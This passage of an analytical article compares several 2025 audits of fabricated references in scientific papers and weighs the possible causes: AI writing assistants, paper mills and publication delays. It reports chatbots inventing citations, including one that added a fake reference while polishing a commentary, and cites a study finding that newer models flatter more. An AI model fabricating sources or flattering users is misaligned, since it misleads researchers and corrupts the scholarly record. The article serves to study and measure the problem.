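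The same reader found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors. One of them, a 2025 materials-science paper, lists at least nine apparently fabricated references whose DOIs don't resolve. PubMed doesn't index that journal, and the finding comes from an online comment, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in biomedicine. But it shows that fabricated references without a working identifier can be easy to find.

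Checking a random sample of 1,000 of the excluded references from late 2025 would directly test whether identifiers explain the gap, and it would take little effort. The sample should contain about 11 fabrications if they do, and probably none if references without an ID are no worse than the others.

The stricter standard of proof explains less of the gap. Some fabricated references could have passed as real because of Topaz and colleagues' filters or Google Scholar's citation-only entries. But this would account for the whole gap only if the system missed 95% of the fabrications it examined. If it missed half, the 7,730 references with an ID would contain two fabrications instead of one, and the fabrication rate needed among the excluded references to explain the gap would barely change.

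Drift in the baseline would narrow the gap by lowering the estimate for PubMed Central. If the true rate there were 0.15%, as in the example with 10% more ordinary failures, it would still be about 11 times Topaz and colleagues' rate. All three explanations probably contribute, but only the missing identifiers could account for most of the difference without an extreme assumption.

### *Nature*'s estimate

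A third estimate, which falls between the other two, comes from Naddaf and Quill's analysis for *Nature*, published in April 2026. They examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature. According to The Slop News' *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*, the team confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the publications, or about 1.6%. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 would contain invalid references.

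Because the estimate rests on only 65 cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 1.2% to 2.0%, or roughly 85,000 to 140,000 papers. The extrapolation also assumes that five large publishers are typical of all scholarly publishing. *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, which sells the citation checker Veracity. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley uses the same product to argue that the right checks can solve the problem. Grounded AI has a commercial interest in the result, as GPTZero does in its own audits.

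The table puts the three estimates on a common scale. The figures marked "calculated" assume 51 references per paper and 1.44 fabricated references per affected paper, the averages in Topaz and colleagues' audit.

| Estimate for 2025 | Papers affected | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 0.22% | 0.013% of those with a PubMed ID (last quarter) |
| *Nature* | 1.6% | 0.05% (calculated) |
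| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | 9% to 10% (calculated) | 0.27% |

The calculated figure in the last row is higher than the 1% to 6% found at most conferences in 2025. But affected papers probably contain more than 1.44 fabrications on average, because that figure excludes fabrications without a PubMed ID. If the average were three, Zhao and colleagues' rate would mean that about 4.6% of papers are affected, still nearly three times *Nature*'s figure. *Nature*'s team may have missed some cases, or Zhao and colleagues may have counted some references that aren't fabricated. The true rate for biomedicine in 2025 could therefore be well below 0.27%, though it is very probably several times 0.013%.

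Few audits of journals have followed. Denny and colleagues included a computing-education journal in their September 2026 audit, but they found only one affected paper in it, which is too few to estimate a rate.

### What the audits show about cause

Topaz told 林 that the study showed that the problem exists but not what causes it. Topaz began the work after a chatbot added an invented reference while polishing a commentary. Topaz had checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed the fake one. Without an account like this, a reader of a published paper can't tell whether a model or a person invented a reference.

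The timing is evidence that language models caused the rise, but it is weaker evidence than Topaz and colleagues suggest. They note that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with the help of these models would appear from mid-2024. But a paper submitted in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, could have appeared by mid-2023. A sharp rise in mid-2024 fits better with researchers adopting the tools gradually during 2023, though any other change in publishing during those months would also fit the dates.

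Some fabricated references may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues found the same two core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers, where others have observed paper-mill activity. The audit covered only open-access articles, so it can't show whether subscription journals have fewer fabricated references.

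Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap. Finding that a mill produced a paper doesn't show whether a person or a model invented its references.

Zhao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a few paper mills account for most of the rise. The increase came mainly from papers in which only a small fraction of the references were unmatched, and it reached journals at every level of impact. Rates were higher in papers with one author or a small team. Researchers with affected papers at first had fewer earlier publications than comparable researchers, but this gap had largely closed by 2025, which suggests that the practice had spread to more established researchers. These correlations across millions of references support AI-assisted writing as a major cause of the increase, but they can't show that it produced any particular reference.

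Better models may eventually slow the rise. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. The audits don't yet show an effect. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off by late 2025. In Topaz and colleagues' data, the rate rose from 51.3 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers over seven weeks, too small a change over that period to show whether growth was slowing. Because of publication delays, references written with models from late 2026 will mostly appear in journals in 2027.
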